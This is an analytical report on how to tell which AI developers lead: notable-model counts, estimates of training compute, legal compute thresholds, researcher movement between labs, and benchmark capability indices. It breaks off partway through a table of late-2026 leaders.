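To find out which developers have trained advanced models, and not just which have the computing power to do so, analysts usually start with a database of AI models that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI uses it each year to produce the best-known ranking of countries by number of notable models. For 2025, the ranking lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

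### How a model becomes "notable"

The database held 3,545 models in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and only some of them are notable. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if any one of these is true:

- Other researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times.
- Its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater.
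- More than a million people use it every month.
- It was the best model in existence at some task of genuine interest.
- It has similar importance in the history of AI.
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be at least as notable as models that meet the other tests.

A model can pass these tests through fame, cost, popularity or skill, so two models can be on the list for unrelated reasons. GraphCast is there because it was the best at forecasting the weather, but it is not considered a frontier model.

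Epoch AI has also changed its tests for notability. An older version, in the *Epoch Database Guide*, required only 1,000 citations. Staff add famous models within days but can take months to add obscure ones, so the count for any year keeps rising after Stanford HAI publishes it.

Late additions can change the counts substantially. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's survey counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024. The 2026 edition counts 50 for 2025 and describes that as a fall, so late additions must have pushed the 2024 figure above 50. The worldwide total also fell, from 98 to 95, in a snapshot that Stanford HAI took in February 2026. The fall may disappear once Epoch AI finishes adding 2025 models.

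### What a count of 50 to 30 leaves out

The 2025 ranking looks sensible at the top, where OpenAI has 19 notable models and Google has 12. Alibaba has 11, Anthropic has 7, SpaceXAI has 5, and DeepSeek and the AI laboratory of the South Korean company LG have 4 each. Meta and the University of Illinois have 3 each. Only one of the 95 models came from academia alone, so most of the Illinois models were presumably joint projects with companies.

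The list gives every model equal weight. Olmo 3 counts as one model for the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and Grok 4, which is far larger, counts as one for SpaceXAI. A developer that releases ten specialised models will therefore outrank one that puts all its effort into two large ones. Epoch AI limits this effect by preferring the version in each model family that used the most compute, but it adds other versions if they are notable in their own right.

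Totals over many years also favour older organisations. Google has produced 191 notable models since 2014, while Anthropic has produced 13, fewer than Oxford University or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In its country figures, Stanford HAI credits a country with a model if at least one author belongs to an institution based there, so a model with forty authors at American institutions and one at a Canadian institution counts once for each country. When Epoch AI compares China with the rest of the world, it instead goes by whether any of the organisations behind a model has its headquarters in China.

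Neither rule works well for multinational companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Britain is credited with one notable model for 2025 and Google with 12. At least 11 of Google's models therefore don't count towards Britain's total, regardless of how many of their developers work in London.

### Why China leads in papers and patents

China leads the United States in AI publications, citations and patents granted, according to Stanford HAI. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. American patents have more influence on average, and South Korea has the most AI patents per person.

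These rankings differ from the model ranking because they measure a different group of people. Thousands of university departments write papers, and a country's total mostly reflects how many researchers it has and how much they publish. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and they have been disclosing less about how they build them. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. A laboratory that stops publishing lowers its country's paper count without losing any ability to train models.

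Paper counts are still useful evidence about the supply of researchers, and China's lead there may matter a great deal in ten years. But paper counts, like the patent count that once put IBM first, are poor evidence of which organisations are at the frontier this year.

### Estimating compute from chips

One way to avoid treating Olmo and Grok as equals is to weight models by their training compute. Epoch AI similarly defines frontier models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. But the leading American companies rarely publish this figure, so outsiders have to estimate it.

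If they know or can guess the hardware, they can multiply:

FLOP = *n* × *r* × *u* × *t*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *r* is each chip's peak speed, *u* is utilisation and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10^14 operations) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 35% utilisation, the total is

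100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30% to 50%, which would give between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP here. Utilisation is usually a smaller source of uncertainty than the number of chips used and the length of the run. Outsiders may know that a company has 100,000 chips in a building without knowing how many it used to train a given model, or for how long.

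### Counting the operations

When a developer publishes the model's design and the amount of data, it is better to count the operations directly, because that needs no guess about utilisation. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

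FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count towards the compute estimate. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives an estimate of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

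The formula is a shortcut, and a more careful count can give a different result. Epoch AI counted the training compute of the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design nearly all language models now share, layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18, mainly because it includes the tables that store a list of numbers for each word, even though looking up a word in a table takes almost no arithmetic.

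### Working backwards from test scores

For the most secretive developers, neither the hardware nor the design may be known. In that case, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models for which both are known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed. It can combine the estimates from several benchmarks with whatever it knows about the developer's chips.

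This method assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the others. Suppose a model's score depends on *a* × *C*, where *C* is its training compute and *a* is the developer's efficiency compared with the models on the curve. Reading compute off the curve then gives *aC* instead of *C*. A developer that is three times as efficient as usual and uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP will appear to have used 1.5 × 10^26, enough to cross California's legal threshold.

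A training compute estimate derived from a model's test scores can't be independent evidence of its capability. Such estimates correlate closely with the scores because they were calculated from them. Epoch AI labels these estimates so that researchers can exclude them from studies of how compute affects performance.

Epoch AI gives each entry in the database a confidence grade. The true value should have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, so the model could be above or below either the European or the Californian threshold.

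### Anthropic's runs were smaller than outsiders thought

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute against a developer's own figures. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic clarified that the figures include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

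Earlier evidence suggested the same. Willison (2025), a programmer, quoted on his blog a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of models from prices and hardware, revised his figures in a comment under the forum post. He had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the first version of Claude Opus 4, assuming roughly 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. He now suggests about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP under the counting formula.

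The revision halves Nesov's estimate of the number of chips but cuts his FLOP estimate by a factor of four. The FLOP estimate falls further because he now thinks Anthropic trained the model with 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, and an H100 does only half as many 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI does not adjust for this difference. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers therefore reaches a FLOP threshold in about half the chip-time of one that uses 16-bit numbers, with no obvious difference in what it gets for the money.

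Kaplan's disclosure covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, probably did use more than 10^26 FLOP. For the others, the disclosure gives only an upper limit, which isn't enough to rank them. But it suggests that lists built on outside estimates put too many models above that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP up to 2028, so any overcount in that data would inflate the forecast.

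According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. At 35% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP is about 80 million H100-hours. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run of that size would have taken all of them less than three days. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a much better guide to capability than training compute.

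Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure helps its case. But the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, so the company has no obvious incentive to understate its compute.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need to reach the same capability as their methods and data improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was falling about sixfold a year.

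At that rate, the models that fall just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be as good as one that needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of a year earlier, or 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP with those of two years earlier.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, and warns that none of the published estimates fully includes improvements in post-training. The choice of rate has a large effect on how soon a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with 10^25:

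| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 2× | 40 months |
| 6× | 15 months |
| 10× | 12 months |
| 50× | 7 months |

A small developer may benefit less than a large one from the same improvement. In experiments described in the newsletter, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of neural network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so some improvements mainly help developers that already train at scale. But followers have other shortcuts, such as distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

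Epoch AI's top-ten definition avoids part of the problem because the threshold rises as developers train larger models. But it still ranks models by compute, so an unusually efficient developer could have the world's most capable model and not make the top ten.

### Who counts as a frontier developer in law

Lawmakers therefore have to regulate a frontier that keeps changing. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but also lets the European Commission designate models below it. New York's RAISE Act and California's law both use 10^26. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two state laws with a third, in Illinois.

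Some proposals would cover companies rather than individual models, applying to any company that spends more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research each year. The White House has gone further and dealt with companies by name. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September.

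Each rule includes some firms for good reasons and misses others that matter:

| Rule | A firm it includes | A firm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Meta, which reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model | DeepSeek, at 3.3 × 10^24 for V3 |
| California: 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | SpaceXAI, since its parent's revenue counts too | Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing |
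| New York: 10^26 FLOP | SpaceXAI, for Grok 4 | Anthropic, if it keeps every run below the line |
| Research spending of $1 billion a year | OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024 | Z.ai, which spent $216 million in a year |
| White House accord | Nvidia, whose own models are not among the best | Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models |

DeepSeek is the most awkward case for the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Its R1 model briefly matched the best American model. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, and that extra training would have had to use twice as much compute as V3 to bring the total to the threshold.

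SpaceXAI's own AI revenue, about $428 million a year, falls just short of California's revenue threshold, but the company meets it because the law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies. If Safe Superintelligence trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer under the law but would not face the heaviest duties.

Lowering the compute threshold would bring in DeepSeek's successors and more of Anthropic's models, but also companies that nobody considers frontier developers. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $20 million, which many start-ups can afford. In October 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Anthropic's draft bill, which would use this threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".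 His objection is good if compute is the only test, but much weaker if a company also has to be large.

Research spending reflects how developers use compute better than any single training run does, since most research compute goes on experiments. A spending test would also still cover a developer that trained more efficiently, as long as it spent the savings on more research. The main difficulty is measurement, because a regulator would have to decide which projects count as frontier AI research and make companies such as Google and Meta separate them from their other research.

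California has yet to settle much of this. In November 2026 it announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi (2026) points out in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI rules in the rest of the United States and abroad.

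## Where AI researchers work and move

Analysts try to track where AI researchers work and which employers they leave and join, because researchers decide which experiments to run with the available computing power. No frontier developer publishes a list of its researchers, so analysts compile their own from public profiles, papers, job postings and press reports.

### Whom each source leaves out

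Much of the data on researchers' moves comes from career profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. Data companies record where people say they work and count a move when the listed employer changes. This method misses anyone without a profile, and it detects moves late because people can take months to update theirs. Zeki Data, the British company that supplies Stanford HAI's talent figures, carries forward a person's last known job and country until the profile changes. This avoids counting departures that did not happen, but it lists some people in jobs they have left.

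The delay may be especially long for Google DeepMind, which reportedly stops some researchers from joining a competitor for six to 12 months after they resign, on full pay and with no work to do (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Some of them probably still list DeepMind as their employer during that time.

Research papers also show where people work, since authors name their employers. They track university researchers well but undercount staff at companies that publish little and engineers who seldom write papers. In 2025 DeepMind began holding back some generative-AI papers for six months (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). A count of authors in those months would have missed some of its researchers.

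Job postings give early evidence of whom a company wants to hire. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the leading laboratories' postings from early March 2026. Research accounted for only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, while sales and related work accounted for 31% and 28%. A company's headcount could therefore grow quickly with little change in its research staff. But a posting may lead to several hires or none, and people whom a company approaches privately don't appear in this data.

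Press reports cover those private approaches, but mostly when the researcher is well known. Keenable automatically compiles lists of reported moves. Its *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market* lists 68 moves between frontier laboratories from January 2025 to 20 August 2026. Keenable's *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gives way to a 2026 exodus* covers two more weeks but lists only 41, so the count depends heavily on how the search is done. Journalists also use profiles. Fortune (2026) took one recruit's new role from LinkedIn when it reported who had joined Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver.

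Even total headcounts are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI companies* takes them from company statements and the press. *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, reports that market research firms often give higher numbers and finds no explanation for the difference. The totals also cover different kinds of staff. OpenAI's headcount includes its salespeople, while DeepMind's excludes Google's general sales force, which sells Gemini.

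### Arrivals and departures at ten companies

Zeki's August 2026 analysis avoids some of these problems because it covers only research and advanced engineering staff. It follows 20,900 people at ten companies and leaves out managers, interns and salespeople. It relies on public information, so it may undercount.

| Company | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
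|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 12 (second quarter of 2023), about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

DeepMind is still growing, and its 27% a year is slightly above the 23% that Zeki gives for the whole sector. The fall in its ratio looks alarming, but the ratio depends on growth as well as on how many people leave. If a company's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* of them leave, then

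arrivals per departure = (*g* + *d*) / *d* = 1 + *g*/*d*.

Suppose two companies each lose 10% of their staff in a year. If one doubles in size, it has 11 arrivals per departure. If the other grows by 10%, it has 2, although its staff are no more likely to leave.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many people leave. With Zeki's growth rates, Anthropic's ratio implies that it lost about 7% of its research and engineering staff in a year, and OpenAI's implies about 21%. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the ratios are for 2025. They still suggest that Anthropic is better at keeping people, and that its fast growth does not fully explain the difference between the ratios.

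The fall in DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures from 12 to 2 could mean that more people left, fewer joined, or both. If 5% of its staff left each year, a ratio of 12 would imply annual growth of 55%, and a ratio of 2 would imply 5%. The starting figure may also be too high, because Google merged its Google Brain team with DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted Brain staff as arrivals when they changed their profiles.

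Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind made 49% of all research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Its share would have fallen this far without any cut in its own hiring if total hiring in the region had grown 2.6-fold.

Zeki also reports that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and in multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, but DeepMind's hiring rate implies a net gain. Zeki's evidence is that these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 departures it would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31.

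### Why a larger laboratory loses more people

The other widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. It uses the data to help the start-ups it funds hire staff, so it benefits from publicity for the data. It found that 80% of people hired by Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately. SignalFire left out SpaceXAI and DeepSeek because they were too new.

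The gap between Anthropic's 80% retention and DeepMind's 78% means very little. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to The Information, so SignalFire can't have followed many more people than that for two full years. In a group of 85, a difference of two percentage points is about two resignations.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It said some of this is to be expected from DeepMind's "larger, tenured team", which suggests that it compared raw numbers of moves. If so, the ratios partly reflect company size.

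If laboratory A has 4,000 staff, laboratory B has 1,000, and 1% of each laboratory's staff move to the other in a year, then 40 people go from A to B and 10 go from B to A. The ratio is four to one in B's favour, even though the staff of each laboratory find the other equally appealing.

The correction is to divide each flow by the number of people who could have made the move. If *M*_AB people move from A to B, *M*_BA move back, and the laboratories have *N*_A and *N*_B staff, then a person at A is

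(*M*_AB / *M*_BA) × (*N*_B / *N*_A)

times as likely to switch as a person at B. In the example, that is 4 × ¼ = 1.

By late 2023, about the middle of the period SignalFire studied, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. Adjusting the 8-to-1 ratio of moves from OpenAI to Anthropic for company size gives 8 × 300/770, or about 3, so an OpenAI employee was still about three times as likely to join Anthropic as an Anthropic employee was to join OpenAI. For size alone to explain the 11-to-1 ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic, DeepMind would have needed about 3,300 staff.

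A fuller correction would also account for the number of job openings, since people can only move to a company that is hiring. During 2023 OpenAI added about 395 people and Anthropic about 215. Adjusting for this raises the ratio from 3 to nearly 6, because Anthropic attracted more people from OpenAI while having fewer jobs to fill. But most of Anthropic's staff had joined within the past year, and people rarely leave a job that quickly, so the ratio still overstates Anthropic's advantage.

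SignalFire also gave no counts. If the 8-to-1 ratio came from 16 moves to Anthropic and 2 to OpenAI, one more move to OpenAI would have cut it to about 5 to 1. Its figures are therefore good evidence that engineers preferred Anthropic to OpenAI in those years, but not a reliable measure of how much.

### Moves between countries

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The United States still has more of them than any other country Zeki covers, with 220,520 in 2025 against 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany.

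Stanford HAI measures these moves as net flow, the number of people who arrive minus the number who leave. If 1,000 people arrive and 900 leave, the net flow is 100. If 1,000 arrive the next year but 980 leave, the net flow falls by 80%, to 20. A fall in net flow may therefore reflect more people leaving America as much as less interest in moving there.

The net flow of AI researchers into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. These figures seem to be monthly averages, because Zeki smooths the data over 12 months and the decimals in the chart fit multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and about 310 in 2025. Even the peak was less than 2% of the number already there, so weak inflows would take many years to erode the American lead.

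Some of the latest fall may also disappear as people who moved in 2025 update their profiles. Until they do, they still count as living in their old country, and smoothing the figures does not correct this.

National totals are a weak guide to frontier developers. Zeki identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data collections or models, and the ten companies' 20,900 staff are equal to about 3% of that. The data also leave out China, the country whose researchers matter most to American policymakers.

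Studies of Chinese AI researchers have mostly used published papers. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. About 47% of the leading researchers had earned their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, up from 11% in China three years earlier. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Data on moves to or from the United States would not include these researchers, who helped build a model that briefly matched the best American one.

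### Meta's 2025 hiring drive

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading developers by hiring their staff. Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. The recruits joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* lists 29 people who joined Meta from other frontier laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026, including 13 each from OpenAI and DeepMind. Among them is Shengjia Zhao, who left OpenAI in June 2025 and became chief scientist of the new laboratory a month later.

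Ranking developers by their famous recruits that autumn would have put Meta at or near the top. Meta also had plenty of money and chips.

Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because Fable came out four weeks later and the score is not for Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder Full. Still, more than a year after its hiring drive, Meta was well behind Anthropic.

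The recruits may still have helped, since nobody knows how good Meta's models would have been without them. By Keenable's count, Meta also lost 18 researchers to other frontier laboratories over the same period, which reduces its net gain to 11. Its wider engineering staff grew in the year to August 2025, when two engineers joined for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

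Thinking Machines Lab is another example of the risk of forecasting from famous names. Despite its early funding, the start-up lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

SignalFire's figures, which covered ordinary engineers as well as stars, would have been a better guide to which organisation would lead. They were published in May 2025 and favoured Anthropic, which had the world's leading model by March 2026. But one success is weak evidence, and the same data put DeepMind well ahead of OpenAI at keeping staff, shortly before DeepMind's problems became public.

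### Do researchers follow success?

Some of the best-known people in AI left DeepMind in 2026. In June Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini and co-wrote the paper that introduced the Transformer, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers followed him. In August the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, and Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind.

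Current and former DeepMind staff told Fortune that people were leaving because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Some had joined to do open-ended research and disliked the shift to products. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) blames problems with DeepMind's models as well as exhausted staff.

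These accounts suggest that an organisation's success attracts talented researchers at least as much as it results from hiring them. Anthropic already had the leading model when Jumper joined, so a forecaster who treats such a move as new evidence of Anthropic's strength is partly counting the same success twice.

Pay clearly matters too, since Meta attracted a fifth of DeepMind's leavers while its models were behind. But it doesn't explain everything, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and said staff were staying anyway. Computing power explains even less, because DeepMind probably had more of it than Anthropic at the end of 2025.

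The moves of ordinary engineers may be a better early signal, because engineers inside a lab can see which projects are going well long before outsiders can test the resulting model. SignalFire's data covered 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI was much larger than Anthropic.

Companies believe that a few people matter a great deal. Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. Google later spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), and he stayed for less than two years. The price reflects what Google expected him to contribute rather than what he did contribute.

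Total research headcount and the movement of prominent researchers can give opposite results. DeepMind gained research staff overall, but 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left since it appeared. That figure is hard to interpret because DeepMind had reportedly moved most of the 29 to other projects during the previous year. Meta and Thinking Machines show that a few famous researchers are not enough to produce a leading model, at least not quickly. Someone who knows which experiments failed at a competitor could still save a laboratory months of work. DeepMind's waiting periods for departing staff limit this advantage, since much of what a researcher knows will be out of date after a year.

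The effect of the 2026 departures on DeepMind will take time to appear, because its next few models will draw on work done before the researchers left. By then, headcounts may be less informative, because coding agents are spreading quickly among researchers, as Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI show. If agents do more of the routine work, a laboratory's progress will depend less on how many engineers it has and more on who chooses the experiments and how much computing power it has to run them.

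## Benchmark scores, capability indices and months of lag

Money, chips and researchers matter because developers use them to build models. The most direct way to see which developers are ahead is therefore to test their models, usually on benchmarks.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get almost everything right, a problem known as saturation. Epoch AI finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic considers the benchmark saturated, as thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A model that scored 95% might be far more capable than Fable 5 or no better. Very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics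 problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

Scores can also mislead. Besides leaked questions, the main worry is that developers tune their models for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would mean their models are further behind than their scores suggest. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of this selection by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones.

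Benchmarks can contain errors. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed small but critical errors in 42% of the problems. In the worst case, where every faulty problem had a wrong answer in the key, a model able to solve 87% of the problems would have scored only about 50% (0.87 × 58%) on the original version.

All scores rose on the corrected version, but the rankings stayed similar. So a flawed benchmark can still be a fair guide to which model is better, even if its percentages mean little. Fable 5 led the new version with 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest, so the corrected benchmark is already close to saturation.

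### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, so that one saturated or faulty test matters less. It uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

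Here *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. For a model with an ECI of 150, *C* − *D* is 150 − 145.4 = 4.6. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%, on WeirdML and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

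| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

The steeper slope makes ARC-AGI better at distinguishing models close to its difficulty. A model needs about 13 more points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. But ARC-AGI barely distinguishes a model at 165 from one at 170, because their expected scores differ by only one percentage point.

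Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected. This works because the results overlap. If two models have both taken ARC-AGI and only one has taken WeirdML, the ARC-AGI results still help to predict how the other would do on WeirdML. In the study behind the index, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so researchers can use the results to study how capability has changed over time without circular reasoning.

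### Anchors and intervals

Capability and difficulty enter the formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to all of them would leave every expected score the same. Doubling them all and halving every slope would also change nothing. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is a twentieth of the improvement between those two models, which came out less than 14 months apart.

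Epoch AI estimates a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% interval. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, so the other intervals describe each model's position relative to the anchors. Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information.

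Some intervals are still very wide. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5, well below GPT-5's score, to 157.8, well above it.

Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, even for models that nobody has retested. Meta's Muse Spark had 154.6 in an Epoch AI dataset from mid-2026 but 152.6 in the data Epoch AI used on 1 September. A two-point gap between models can therefore appear or vanish without any change in the models.

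### Averages and votes

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler measure, the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores on a set of current benchmarks. It is easy to understand, but it treats a rise from 97% to 98% on one test the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, whereas the ECI formula would treat the first as a much larger improvement. A fixed set of hard tests also measures older models poorly. yaroslavvb (2026) notes in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that models from 2023 score so low on the index that their order is unreliable.

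Another option is to ask people which model they prefer. On the website Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. If model A has a rating *R*_A and model B has *R*_B, the probability that A wins a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B) / 400)).

This is the same curve as in the ECI, except that it compares a model with another model instead of with a benchmark. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes.

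Ratings based on people's votes between models' answers do not saturate as a fixed set of questions does, because there is always another model to compare. But the votes measure what people like, including an answer's style, and most voters cannot tell which of two long proofs is correct. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

### Who was ahead in late 2026

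Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show two developers ahead of the rest:

| Developer | Best model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
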